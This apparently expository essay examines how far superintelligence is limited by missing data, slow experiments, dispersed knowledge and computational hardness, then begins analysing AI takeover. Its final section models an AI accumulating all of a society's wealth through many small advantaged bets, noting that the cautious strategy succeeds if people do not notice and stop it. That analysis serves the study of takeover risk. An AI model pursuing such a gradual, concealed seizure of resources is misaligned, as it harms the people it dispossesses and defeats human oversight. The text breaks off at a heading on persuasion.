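In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a world of people with an average IQ of 140 who notice the stars flickering in a pattern. The flickers encode a picture of another universe, sent at one bit per second, and a new picture follows every ten years. Physicists narrow the explanations of the first picture to two, then use the second picture to rule one out. After the third, they can predict the rest almost exactly. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple.

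titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that pseudonym, examined this claim in a 2023 blog post by asking what the frames would reveal. If the apple's heights in three frames are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the time between frames is Δt, its acceleration is

(x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃) / Δt²

This is a single number, and a viewer without a ruler or a clock does not know its units. Many theories fit it. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up. Objects might have some hidden property, like electric charge, that pulls them down. Newton's theory fits too, but only if an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than the apple is outside the picture.

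More frames of the same scene would hardly help. Over a fall of one metre, gravity grows stronger by about three parts in ten million under Newton's inverse-square law and by nearly five under an inverse-cube law, and no webcam could detect the difference. A second apple would not help either. If each apple weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is

6.67 × 10^−11 × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons

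In ten seconds, the gravitational attraction between the apples would move each one by about a billionth of a metre, while a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal reveals at the end that the post's two pictures, of an apple and some grass, were computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so nobody could have deduced either theory from the pictures.

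titotal argues against a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses, and perhaps not the leading one, whereas titotal took him to mean that the superintelligence would think it fairly likely. A mind that had explored all of mathematics might well have the theory on its list. Yudkowsky also accepts that data have a limit. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, and a bit unrelated to a question says nothing about it. A single frame from a basic webcam has about seven million bits, far more than anyone would need to write down the equations of physics, but hardly any of those bits depend on how gravity works.

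Someone who has to act on one of several competing theories needs to know which is true. By the 1840s astronomers had known for years that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this and told observers where to look. They found Neptune on the first night. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain a small drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers spent decades looking for it, but it did not exist. Einstein explained the drift in 1915 with general relativity. An unseen planet and a new law of gravity both fitted the numbers, and better reasoning about the numbers alone could not have shown which was right. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story read the aliens' physics papers and use the aliens' laboratories before they carry out their plans.

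### What missing data leave open

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski describe this problem in general terms in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. When some data are missing, even the best possible reasoner can often only narrow the answer to a range.

Suppose that 1,000 patients take a new drug. A year later 800 of them come back, of whom 600 have recovered, and nobody knows what happened to the other 200. If none of the missing patients recovered, the recovery rate is 60%. If they all did, it is 80%. In general, if researchers observe a share r of the outcomes, and those outcomes average m on a scale from 0 to 1, the average for everyone lies between

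r × m  and  r × m + (1 − r)

The width of the range is 1 − r, the share of missing outcomes. A trial with 10,000 patients and the same drop-out rate would have an equally wide range. To narrow it, researchers need either an assumption about the missing patients or a different kind of data.

| What the researchers add | Possible recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% to 80% |
| An assumption that the missing patients' rate is within 20 points of the others' | 71% to 79% |
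| An assumption that the missing patients recovered at the same rate as the others | 75% |
| A search that traces 150 of the missing patients and finds that 90 recovered | 69% to 74% |

In this example, the search proves the exact figure of 75% wrong, although it looks the most useful. In general, stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that deserve less trust, a pattern Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

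Election polls are an extreme case. In one American poll from May 2024, fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted answered, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. Without any assumption about the people who didn't answer, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters do much better in practice because data from past elections give them some idea of how people who answer differ from people who don't. Those data can mislead them when the difference changes.

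A planner who compares two courses of action is always missing data, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Suppose half of a group of patients chose treatment A and 70% of them recovered, while the other half chose treatment B and 50% recovered. Perhaps A is better, or perhaps healthier patients preferred it. If everyone had taken A, the recovery rate could have been between 35% and 85%, depending on how the patients who chose B would have responded. For B the range is 25% to 75%. Dominitz and Manski favour a rule that selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the most it could fall short of the alternative. Giving everyone A could be at most 40 points worse than giving everyone B (75 − 35), while B could be as much as 60 points worse than A (85 − 25), so the rule selects A. An intelligent planner can therefore choose sensibly without knowing which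 treatment works better. To find out, it would have to assign the treatments at random and wait for the results.

The formula holds for any mind with the same data and assumptions. Dominitz and Manski also see no sign that the current kind of AI will handle missing data better than people do, because the published methods they found mostly assume that missing cases resemble the observed ones. This is weaker evidence, since it concerns what programmers usually do. A machine could learn the economists' methods from their papers. It might also be able to justify a narrower range because it knew something about the missing patients or found hospital records that nobody had thought to check. Dominitz and Manski accept that some future form of AI might find an approach nobody can now imagine.

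### Thinkism and the returns to intelligence

On his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that thought does not need new data "thinkism". He argues that no intelligence, however great, could discover how cells age by reading and thinking about the existing literature, or get a fusion reactor working in a day by thinking about past experiments. Kelly (2017) lists five "heresies" against the usual expectations of superintelligence, including that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

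It is more useful to ask how much progress extra intelligence would bring than to treat the matter as all or nothing, as Kelly does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks this in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares intelligence to the inputs that economists study. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots achieves little once it has run out of planes. Amodei proposes to study the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking which other inputs run short when intelligence is plentiful.

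Amodei names five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Cells, animals and machinery work at their own speed. Some fields lack data, such as particle physics, where getting more depends on building a larger accelerator. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and people's reluctance to change slow down many things that are technically possible. The laws of physics make some things impossible. He expects all of these limits except the laws of physics to restrict AI heavily at first and less over time, as AI finds ways around them. He thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

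Simple arithmetic shows what such a forecast requires. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, of which a share f is thinking and the rest is waiting for the world. If thinking becomes s times faster, the project takes (1 − f) + f/s, so the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking takes up half of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the whole project becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98, times faster. This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program will run with extra processors.

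| Share of the work that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speed-up can come true only if AI can remove at least nine tenths of the time that biology now takes. Yudkowsky guesses that researchers who think a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster, which implies that waiting takes up only about 2% of their work. People who disagree about the effects of superintelligence may therefore be disagreeing about f, which anyone could try to measure in a particular field.

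### Drug trials and software releases

Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped the company choose the protein that the drug acts on and design the molecule. Getting from the protein to the molecule took about 18 months, from 2019 to early 2021. But a new drug must also pass several stages of trials in patients before regulators approve it. If rentosertib passed them all by 2029 or 2030, the whole process would have taken about ten or eleven years. Had the AI designed the drug instantly, patients would get it only about a year and a half sooner.

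Trials take long partly because bodies do. Researchers who want to know how a drug affects breathing after a year have to wait for a year. They also need many patients. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in a thousand, the chance that a trial of n patients includes at least one such case is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which reaches 95% only when n is about 3,000. A better chemist could design a drug less likely to cause such reactions, but to confirm its safety without patients, someone would need a far better model of the human body than exists today.

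The Covid-19 vaccines show that little of the time needed to develop a vaccine goes into thinking, and that much of the waiting is avoidable. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it in December. Nearly all of those eleven months went into testing and manufacture, yet even that was fast, since vaccines had typically taken about ten years. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, and the disease was so common that enough volunteers caught it within a few months to give clear results. Money and urgency removed most of the delay without any increase in intelligence. A superintelligence that could persuade governments to act this way more often might speed up medicine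 considerably, but it would depend on their cooperation.

Software ought to be easier to speed up, because a programmer can test most changes in seconds. But suppose that AI lets a company write code 2.8 times as fast, and that the company still finishes new software only 1.3 times as fast as before. The formula then gives

1.3 = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/2.8), so f ≈ 0.36

In this company, writing code would be only about a third of the work of releasing software. The rest would include deciding what to build, checking it and agreeing on it. Much of that is also mental work, so better AI could take over more of it, but no AI can observe a year of a patient's health in less than a year.

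### How far better guesses can speed up a search

The speed-up formula treats a better mind as one that has the same ideas faster. A better mind might also have better ideas and so waste fewer experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to put a limit on this advantage. In the model, an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis from a pool and tests it. A share r of the pool would be useful. With probability β the agent recognises the best hypothesis, and otherwise it picks one at random, so each test has a chance of success of

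β + (1 − β) × r

A more intelligent agent has a higher β, but its tests take just as long as anyone else's. The ratio of two agents' chances of success on each test is therefore how many times faster the more intelligent one can expect to succeed. Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. If half of the hypotheses are useful, the superintelligence is only about 1.7 times as fast (0.95/0.55), because even random guesses often work. If 5% are useful, it is about 6.2 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the ratio rises toward a maximum of 9 (0.9/0.1).

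Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, also simulated longer searches in which some discoveries make others possible. When each test took 100 units of time, as in laboratory work, the ordinary agent needed 8,753 units on average to make every discovery it could, and the superintelligence needed 979. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis still needed 902. When each test took one unit, as in software, the superintelligence finished in 10.5. Luuk concludes that much greater intelligence need not bring rapid progress, because intelligence matters most where good hypotheses are rare, and someone still has to test each hypothesis in the physical world.

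The conclusion about waiting is sound, but the limit of nine follows from the values Luuk chose. If people recognised the best hypothesis only once in a thousand tries, the limit would be 900. Chemists estimate that there are about 10^33 possible drug-like molecules, and nobody has measured how often people pick the best of those they could test next. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect a ceiling near the human level.

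It also keeps r fixed and has both agents choose from the same pool of hypotheses. Luuk recognises that r changes as agents use up good hypotheses or eliminate bad ones, and the simulations allow for this. The shared pool is the more restrictive assumption. Doctors who tested only herbs would never have found penicillin, however well they chose the herbs. If a better theory leads to hypotheses that people have never considered, people have no chance of finding them for the time being, and the ratio between the two agents has no limit.

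### Getting more from each experiment

In Luuk's model, each test also gives a yes-or-no result about one hypothesis. A clever experimenter can often do much better. If one of 1,024 blood samples is contaminated and each test takes a week, testing one sample at a time will take about 512 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. The experimenter could instead mix half of the samples together and test the mixture, which rules out half of them at once. After ten such tests, only one sample is left. The experimenter could even finish in a single week by giving each sample a different ten-digit binary number and testing ten mixtures at the same time, one for each digit, with each mixture containing all the samples that have a 1 in that place. The ten results give the digits of the contaminated sample's number.

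The second experimenter had no better idea than the first which sample was contaminated. The entire gain came from asking better questions and working in parallel, and in Luuk's model it would not count as intelligence. (Luuk argues that more informative tests would save only a constant factor, but here that factor is about 50 in the number of tests and 500 in time.) Better-designed experiments also change the speed-up formula, because they shorten the waiting as well as the thinking. If thinking is half of a project and becomes 100 times faster, and better design cuts the waiting to a fifth, the speed-up is

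1 / (0.5/5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 9.5

instead of about two. But the test in the example still takes a week. Parallel work also can't help when nobody can design one experiment before seeing the result of another. Some experiments need equipment that does not exist yet. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012, after building a 27-kilometre accelerator.

Researchers can now test how well machines design experiments. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes five simulated worlds, each with about five laws unlike those on Earth. ARIA kept the laws secret so that no AI could have read about them, and gave AI agents up to 24 hours to discover them with simulated instruments. Scores rose sharply over the six months before the report in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, and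 Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal relationship in another world. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three laws, and some of the laws there were not found by any model. The scoring was generous, because ARIA counted each model's best run of three and did not penalise false laws. Still, the results show that AI can discover some laws that were not in its training data when experiments are cheap and quick.

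Simulation can be a cheap and quick substitute for real-world experiments if people already know the relevant laws well enough. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on computer models and laboratory experiments to check that its weapons would still work. But engineers could calibrate those models against more than a thousand earlier explosions. A simulated patient would be only as reliable as the biology programmed into it, and much of the biology it would need is still unknown.

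People may also have missed a great deal in the data they already have. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described how fish oil affects the blood, and another described related abnormalities in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson, who had no medical training, suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. Amodei's example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial defence system. Scientists first noticed that system's DNA sequences in the 1980s, about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. A machine that had read everything might find many more such connections, which counts against the strongest version of Kelly's charge. Someone would still have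 to run the trials, but finding ideas worth testing could take much less time.

### Knowledge scattered among people

Some of the facts a planner needs exist only in other people's heads. The economist Friedrich Hayek used this point against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). A shipper knows which steamer has room in its hold this week, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. An economy depends on millions of such facts, which change daily, and nobody could collect them all in one place. Hayek argued that prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and its users economise, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

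A superintelligence could not deduce from first principles which machine is idle. It would face Hayek's problem in running a large company, and much more so in running a country. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi's best-known objection to planning is the computing time an ideal plan would take, but he also points out that a planner must decide how much of one good is worth giving up for another. People disagree about such trade-offs, and no calculation can settle the disagreement. Shalizi does not conclude that markets have solved the problem, because prices give decision-makers all the information they need only under conditions far from those of any real economy, and markets respond to people's needs only as far as those people can pay.

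Economists disagree about whether AI changes this. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that it could, because AI can turn unspoken local knowledge into a form others can use and can process far more information in one place. Both effects would favour larger and more centralised organisations. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argued the opposite in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), partly because people change their behaviour when a planner changes the rules, which makes past data a poor guide.

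Each side is right about a different kind of knowledge. A supermarket chain already knows roughly what is on the shelves in every branch, which no planner in 1945 could have known about a whole country. But it doesn't know how many customers would buy a product at a price it has never charged. This is a missing outcome of the kind Dominitz and Manski describe, and the chain can learn it only by changing the price. People may also have reasons to hide what they know. Soviet factory managers who reported their full capacity could expect a higher target the following year, so many understated it. A more intelligent planner would still have had to give them a reason to report it honestly.

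An AI might get around part of the problem by putting copies of itself in every branch and workshop instead of planning from a centre. The copies could learn what the staff know and share it with one another far more fully than human managers can. The problem Hayek identified would then limit how quickly the system could take over an organisation's work, because the copies would first have to be there and watch. Staff would also have some bargaining power until the copies had acquired their knowledge.

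### A minimum time for each round of self-improvement

AI research has its own waiting times, which affect how quickly recursive self-improvement could go. Ord focuses on the generation time, which is the time from one improvement to the next that builds on it. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

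Some theories of an intelligence explosion predict that capability will rise towards infinity by a particular date. Ord illustrates this with a model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

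2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and the model predicts infinite speed after four years. Ord proves that growth of this kind is impossible if the generation time has a minimum, however large each improvement is. Only a finite number of rounds can then fit into any period, and each of them adds a finite amount.

Growth can still be fast if each doubling must take some minimum time. Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's model can take less than a month. After four years the computers would be 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed would double every month, a 4,096-fold increase per year. The minimum prevents the speed from becoming infinite, but an outside observer might hardly notice the difference until some other limit stopped the growth.

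Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Growth would first speed up as AI took over the research and shortened the time between one generation of AI and the next. Once that time could get no shorter, growth would settle into a steady exponential at machine speed, then level off as capability approached a ceiling. Genewein and colleagues also expect obstacles to slow such growth long before it became infinite, but they say nobody knows at what point. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, so that outsiders could see whether these were getting shorter.

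## The computing cost of finding a good plan

A planner that knew every relevant fact would still have to choose among possible plans, and there are usually far too many to check. If no computer could find the best one in a reasonable time, a superintelligence would have to settle for a fairly good plan, as people do, and its advantage over them might be small.

### How the number of plans grows

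With b choices at each of n steps, there are bⁿ possible plans. Ten choices at each of 20 steps give 10^20 plans, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need more than 3,000 years. If the planner has time to check only N plans, the number of steps it can search completely is

n = log N / log b

The number of steps ahead that a complete search can cover therefore grows slowly with computing power, much as the forecast of a chaotic system lengthens slowly with better measurements. The next table shows how many steps ahead a computer could search in a year.

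| Speed of the computer | 10 choices per step | 5 choices | 2 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion plans a second | 16 steps | 23 steps | 54 steps |
| A thousand times faster | 19 | 27 | 64 |
| A million times faster | 22 | 32 | 74 |

A planner who could immediately rule out eight of the ten options at each step would see 54 steps ahead instead of 16, while a computer a million times faster would add only six steps to the original 16. Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and that progress in AI has come from searching more efficiently.

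Sometimes a planner can skip options without risk of missing the best one. Once a chess program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. At best, this reduces the number of positions it must examine from bⁿ to about the square root of bⁿ, so the program can look twice as far ahead with the same amount of computing.

### What theorists have proved about planning

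In the standard mathematical model of planning, a list of yes-or-no facts describes the world. Each action requires some facts to be true and changes others, and the planner has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Fifty facts allow 2^50 situations, or about 10^15. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, given unlimited time, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Most experts believe that no method solves all such problems quickly. Even writing down the plan can take too long. A description of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle fits on a page, but each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

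Planning is at least as hard when the planner has only partial information, because it must decide how to respond to each thing it might learn. Ten choices at each of five steps give 100,000 fixed plans. If the planner also learns the answer to a yes-or-no question after each step, a full plan contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decisions, which gives 10^31 possible plans. If plans can be any length, the problem is undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program, however fast the computer running it, can always tell whether some plan would succeed with more than a given probability.

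These theorems apply to people as much as to machines. They rule out a perfect planner, but they don't show how far people are from the best possible planning.

### The best possible agent

AIXI, the idealised agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, shows what perfect planning would involve. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works, giving more weight to shorter programs, and drops each program that contradicts its observations. Then it uses the remaining programs to calculate how much reward each course of action would bring, takes the first step of the best one, and repeats the process. It experiments whenever it expects the knowledge gained to bring more reward than it gives up by experimenting.

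No computer can run AIXI, because it has to consider infinitely many programs, and some of them never finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can always tell whether a program will finish, so a computer trying to run AIXI might wait forever for a prediction.

Hutter also described a version that limits the length of the programs it considers and how long each one runs. A computer could run this version in principle, but every extra bit of length doubles the work. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. A computer that tested 10^18 programs a second would need about 40,000 years to make one decision.

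Practical approximations have to give up most of AIXI's generality. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built one that uses a much narrower set of hypotheses and samples possible futures instead of checking them all. It learned noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man from experience alone. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a language model to predict huge amounts of text is another rough approximation, because most of AIXI's computation could in principle go into prediction. They say the theoretical arguments that today's methods could lead to superintelligence are neither complete nor conclusive.

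### Why hard problems are often easy in practice

Naam, the investor who criticised forecasts based on METR's chart, argues that computational difficulty prevents AI from improving itself explosively. Chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet many molecules are still too complex to simulate exactly. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The new AI would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

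Gwern Branwen replies to this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself, immediately producing a system at 100% of its own level. Naam's calculation also assumes that the AI has a fixed amount of computing power, though an intelligent system might well obtain more.

Branwen's broader reply is that theorems about hard problems usually concern methods that find the exact best answer in every case, including the worst. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities, is famously hard, but researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 locations, out of more than 10^386,000 possible tours. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one. Finding the exact shortest tour, rather than one this close to it, can take an enormous amount of computation,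 and a delivery company hardly needs that precision.

Planning problems can be just as forgiving. Branwen cites a 2012 program by Jussi Rintanen that solved a satellite-scheduling problem with 989,250 possible actions and 20 time steps. Even with one action per step, there would be about 10^120 possible plans. The program found one that worked in 14.5 seconds of searching and never had to undo a choice. Like many practical problems, this one had a structure that made good choices easy to recognise.

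The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow agrees that such success is now normal. In Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), he tells students that they will rarely meet a problem a computer can't solve unless they go looking for one. This may be partly because people avoid projects they can't plan, so the problems they bring to computers are easier than the ones they leave alone.

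*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI or people, which is too strong. Cryptographers base codes on problems that seem hard in almost every case, and a nearly correct key is useless to a spy. A plan that depended on breaking a good code could therefore fail for lack of computing power, however intelligent the planner. But most plans don't require breaking a code, and a spy can often steal the key or bribe someone who has it.

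Even where machines and people face the same barrier, a slightly better planner may gain a lot. Branwen notes that shipping companies keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit. If a company keeps 3% and better routes cut its costs by 1%, its profit rises by almost a third. Small advantages can also compound. A company that gained 1% more than its rival from each of 200 successive decisions would end up seven times as large as its rival if it reinvested each gain. In a passage Branwen quotes, Scott Aaronson says that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly, because they would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

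### A hardness assumption that was false

Two results from autumn 2026 show how unreliable expert beliefs about the limits of computation can be. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a group of true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, for example "A is true, or B is true, or C is false." With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, and the best methods known to work in every case took time that grew exponentially with n.

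In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some constant c above zero, every method needs a time of at least

2^(cn)

If c were 0.1, for example, ten more variables would always double the work. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that the known methods for many other problems were close to the best possible.

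On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The new algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time that grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c above zero. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found a similar algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. Mathematicians posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports another from late November. These simple proofs suggest that people could have found one much earlier if they had looked in the right place.

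The discovery has not helped any practical planner so far. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs that engineers already use. He explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm also brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The refutation removes only one reason for thinking the other problems are hard and does not show that they are easy.

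### An exact distance from the limit

The other result concerns matrix multiplication, an operation computers use constantly to combine two square tables of numbers. For tables with n rows, the method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply tables with two rows using seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a large table reduces the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. Many of them expected the true limit to be 2. It can't be lower than that because the answer has n² entries.

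In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that matrix multiplication can achieve an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Several researchers have since re-proved it, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) spells out a method. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. It shows that a faster method could be used to shrink a certain kind of network, which checks a list for repeated words, below its proven minimum size.

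| Method or limit | Exponent | Operations when n is 10,000, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Best human result, 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| True limit, which AI reached in 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| Limit that many experts expected | 2 | 0.1 billion |

This is a rare case in which we know exactly how much room for improvement was left. People had covered 84% of the distance from 3 to the true limit. Before the proof, someone who expected a limit of 2 would have put the figure at 63%. At this size, the best human method still needed about three times as many operations as the limit, and the ratio grows with n. People were quite close to the ceiling, but they could not have learned how close from their own slow progress. In practice there may be no room for improvement, because Maier expects a result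 about ever larger tables to change nothing in practical computing.

Experts were too pessimistic about 3-SAT and too optimistic about matrix multiplication. Claims about what is possible or impossible are therefore unreliable when they rest only on what people have managed so far. A proof, by contrast, holds for any intelligence, so no superintelligence will ever multiply matrices with an exponent below 2.25.

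### P versus NP

The best-known open question about hard problems is whether P equals NP, that is, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group, but among three billion users there are more than 10^2,000 groups to try, and nobody knows a method that always works and is much faster than trying them all.

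Finding a plan of limited length is a problem of this kind if the planner can predict exactly what each action will do. If P equalled NP and the method were fast in practice, a computer could find such a plan whenever one existed. Most experts believe that P and NP differ. Fortnow does not expect AI to settle the question soon, and he notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the open problems it tried for the October release. He also struggles to name practical problems, apart from breaking codes, that still require P to equal NP. So a superintelligence might lose little if they differ.

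### What physics allows

Physics also limits how much computing anyone can do. The Landauer limit on energy, which may be about a million times below what the brain uses, applies only to erasing bits, so computers that erased almost nothing could in principle use even less. The physicist Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived a limit on speed from the energy contained in matter. A computer of mass m can process at most

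mc² / h

bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. This is about 1.4 × 10^50 for each kilogram. If the brain's synapses pass on 10^15 signals a second, the limit for a computer of the same mass is about 10^35 times higher. No practical machine will come near it, because the computer would have to turn all of its mass into energy.

The speed of light limits how large a fast-thinking machine can be. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 thousandths of a second to cross the brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A machine the size of a small country could therefore send signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

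These limits are all far above the human level, but the extra computing power would extend a brute-force search only slightly. With ten choices at each step, a machine 10^35 times as fast as another could search only 35 steps further in the same time. To plan much further, it would need better judgement about which options to ignore, and we can't tell from physics how good such judgement can be.

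### Whether an agent can know its own limits

A planner also has to decide how far ahead to plan. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no agent can always work out how far ahead it can predict. The argument combines the exponential growth of errors in chaotic systems with Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. To calculate this limit, an agent would have to verify that its forecasts stay accurate from every possible starting state. Ganguly compares this to deciding whether a program will ever finish, which no method can do for every program.

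The paper only sketches a proof. Even if the proof can be completed, it would show only that no single method gives the right horizon for every possible chaotic environment. An agent could still estimate the horizon in the environments it cares about, as AI Impacts did for pinball.

An agent can also keep a record of its forecasts and see when they stop being accurate, as weather forecasters do. The record can't prove that the next forecast will be accurate, but a planner needs only a reasonable estimate and can allow a margin for error. Ganguly suggests that mistakes in long chains of reasoning may come from the same limits, but offers this as an illustration rather than evidence. The million-move solution to the Towers of Hanoi shows that a system can prevent such mistakes from accumulating in at least some tasks.

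The argument would apply equally to people, so it gives no reason to expect a ceiling near their level. It is more useful as a warning about unfamiliar situations. An agent new to a country or market would have no record of forecasts to consult, and it might have to test its predictions on small decisions before it could safely rely on a long plan.

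## Persuasion, opponents and the advantage a takeover would need

Chaos, missing data and hard computations limit an AI's opponents as well as the AI. To win a contest, it only has to do better than they do, and a small advantage is enough if there are many rounds. Suppose an AI starts with 10 of the 1,000 units of wealth in a society, and people have the rest. In each round both sides stake one unit, and the AI wins with probability p. If r = (1 − p)/p, its chance of eventually winning everything is

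(1 − r^10) / (1 − r^1000)

or 1% if p is one half. The next table compares this cautious strategy with one in which the AI stakes all it has each time, or as much as it still needs.

| AI's chance of winning each round | Chance of winning everything with small stakes | With the largest possible stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 51% | 33% | 1% |
| 55% | 87% | 2% |
| 60% | 98% | 4% |

An AI that won 55% of the rounds would probably take everything if it made small bets, and would almost certainly fail if it made large ones. But the cautious strategy takes about 8,600 rounds on average, and people could refuse to keep playing. Casinos bar blackjack players who count cards, although counting gives them an advantage of only about 1%. The advantage an AI needs therefore depends on how many times it can use that advantage before people notice and stop it.

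### Persuading people against their own interests

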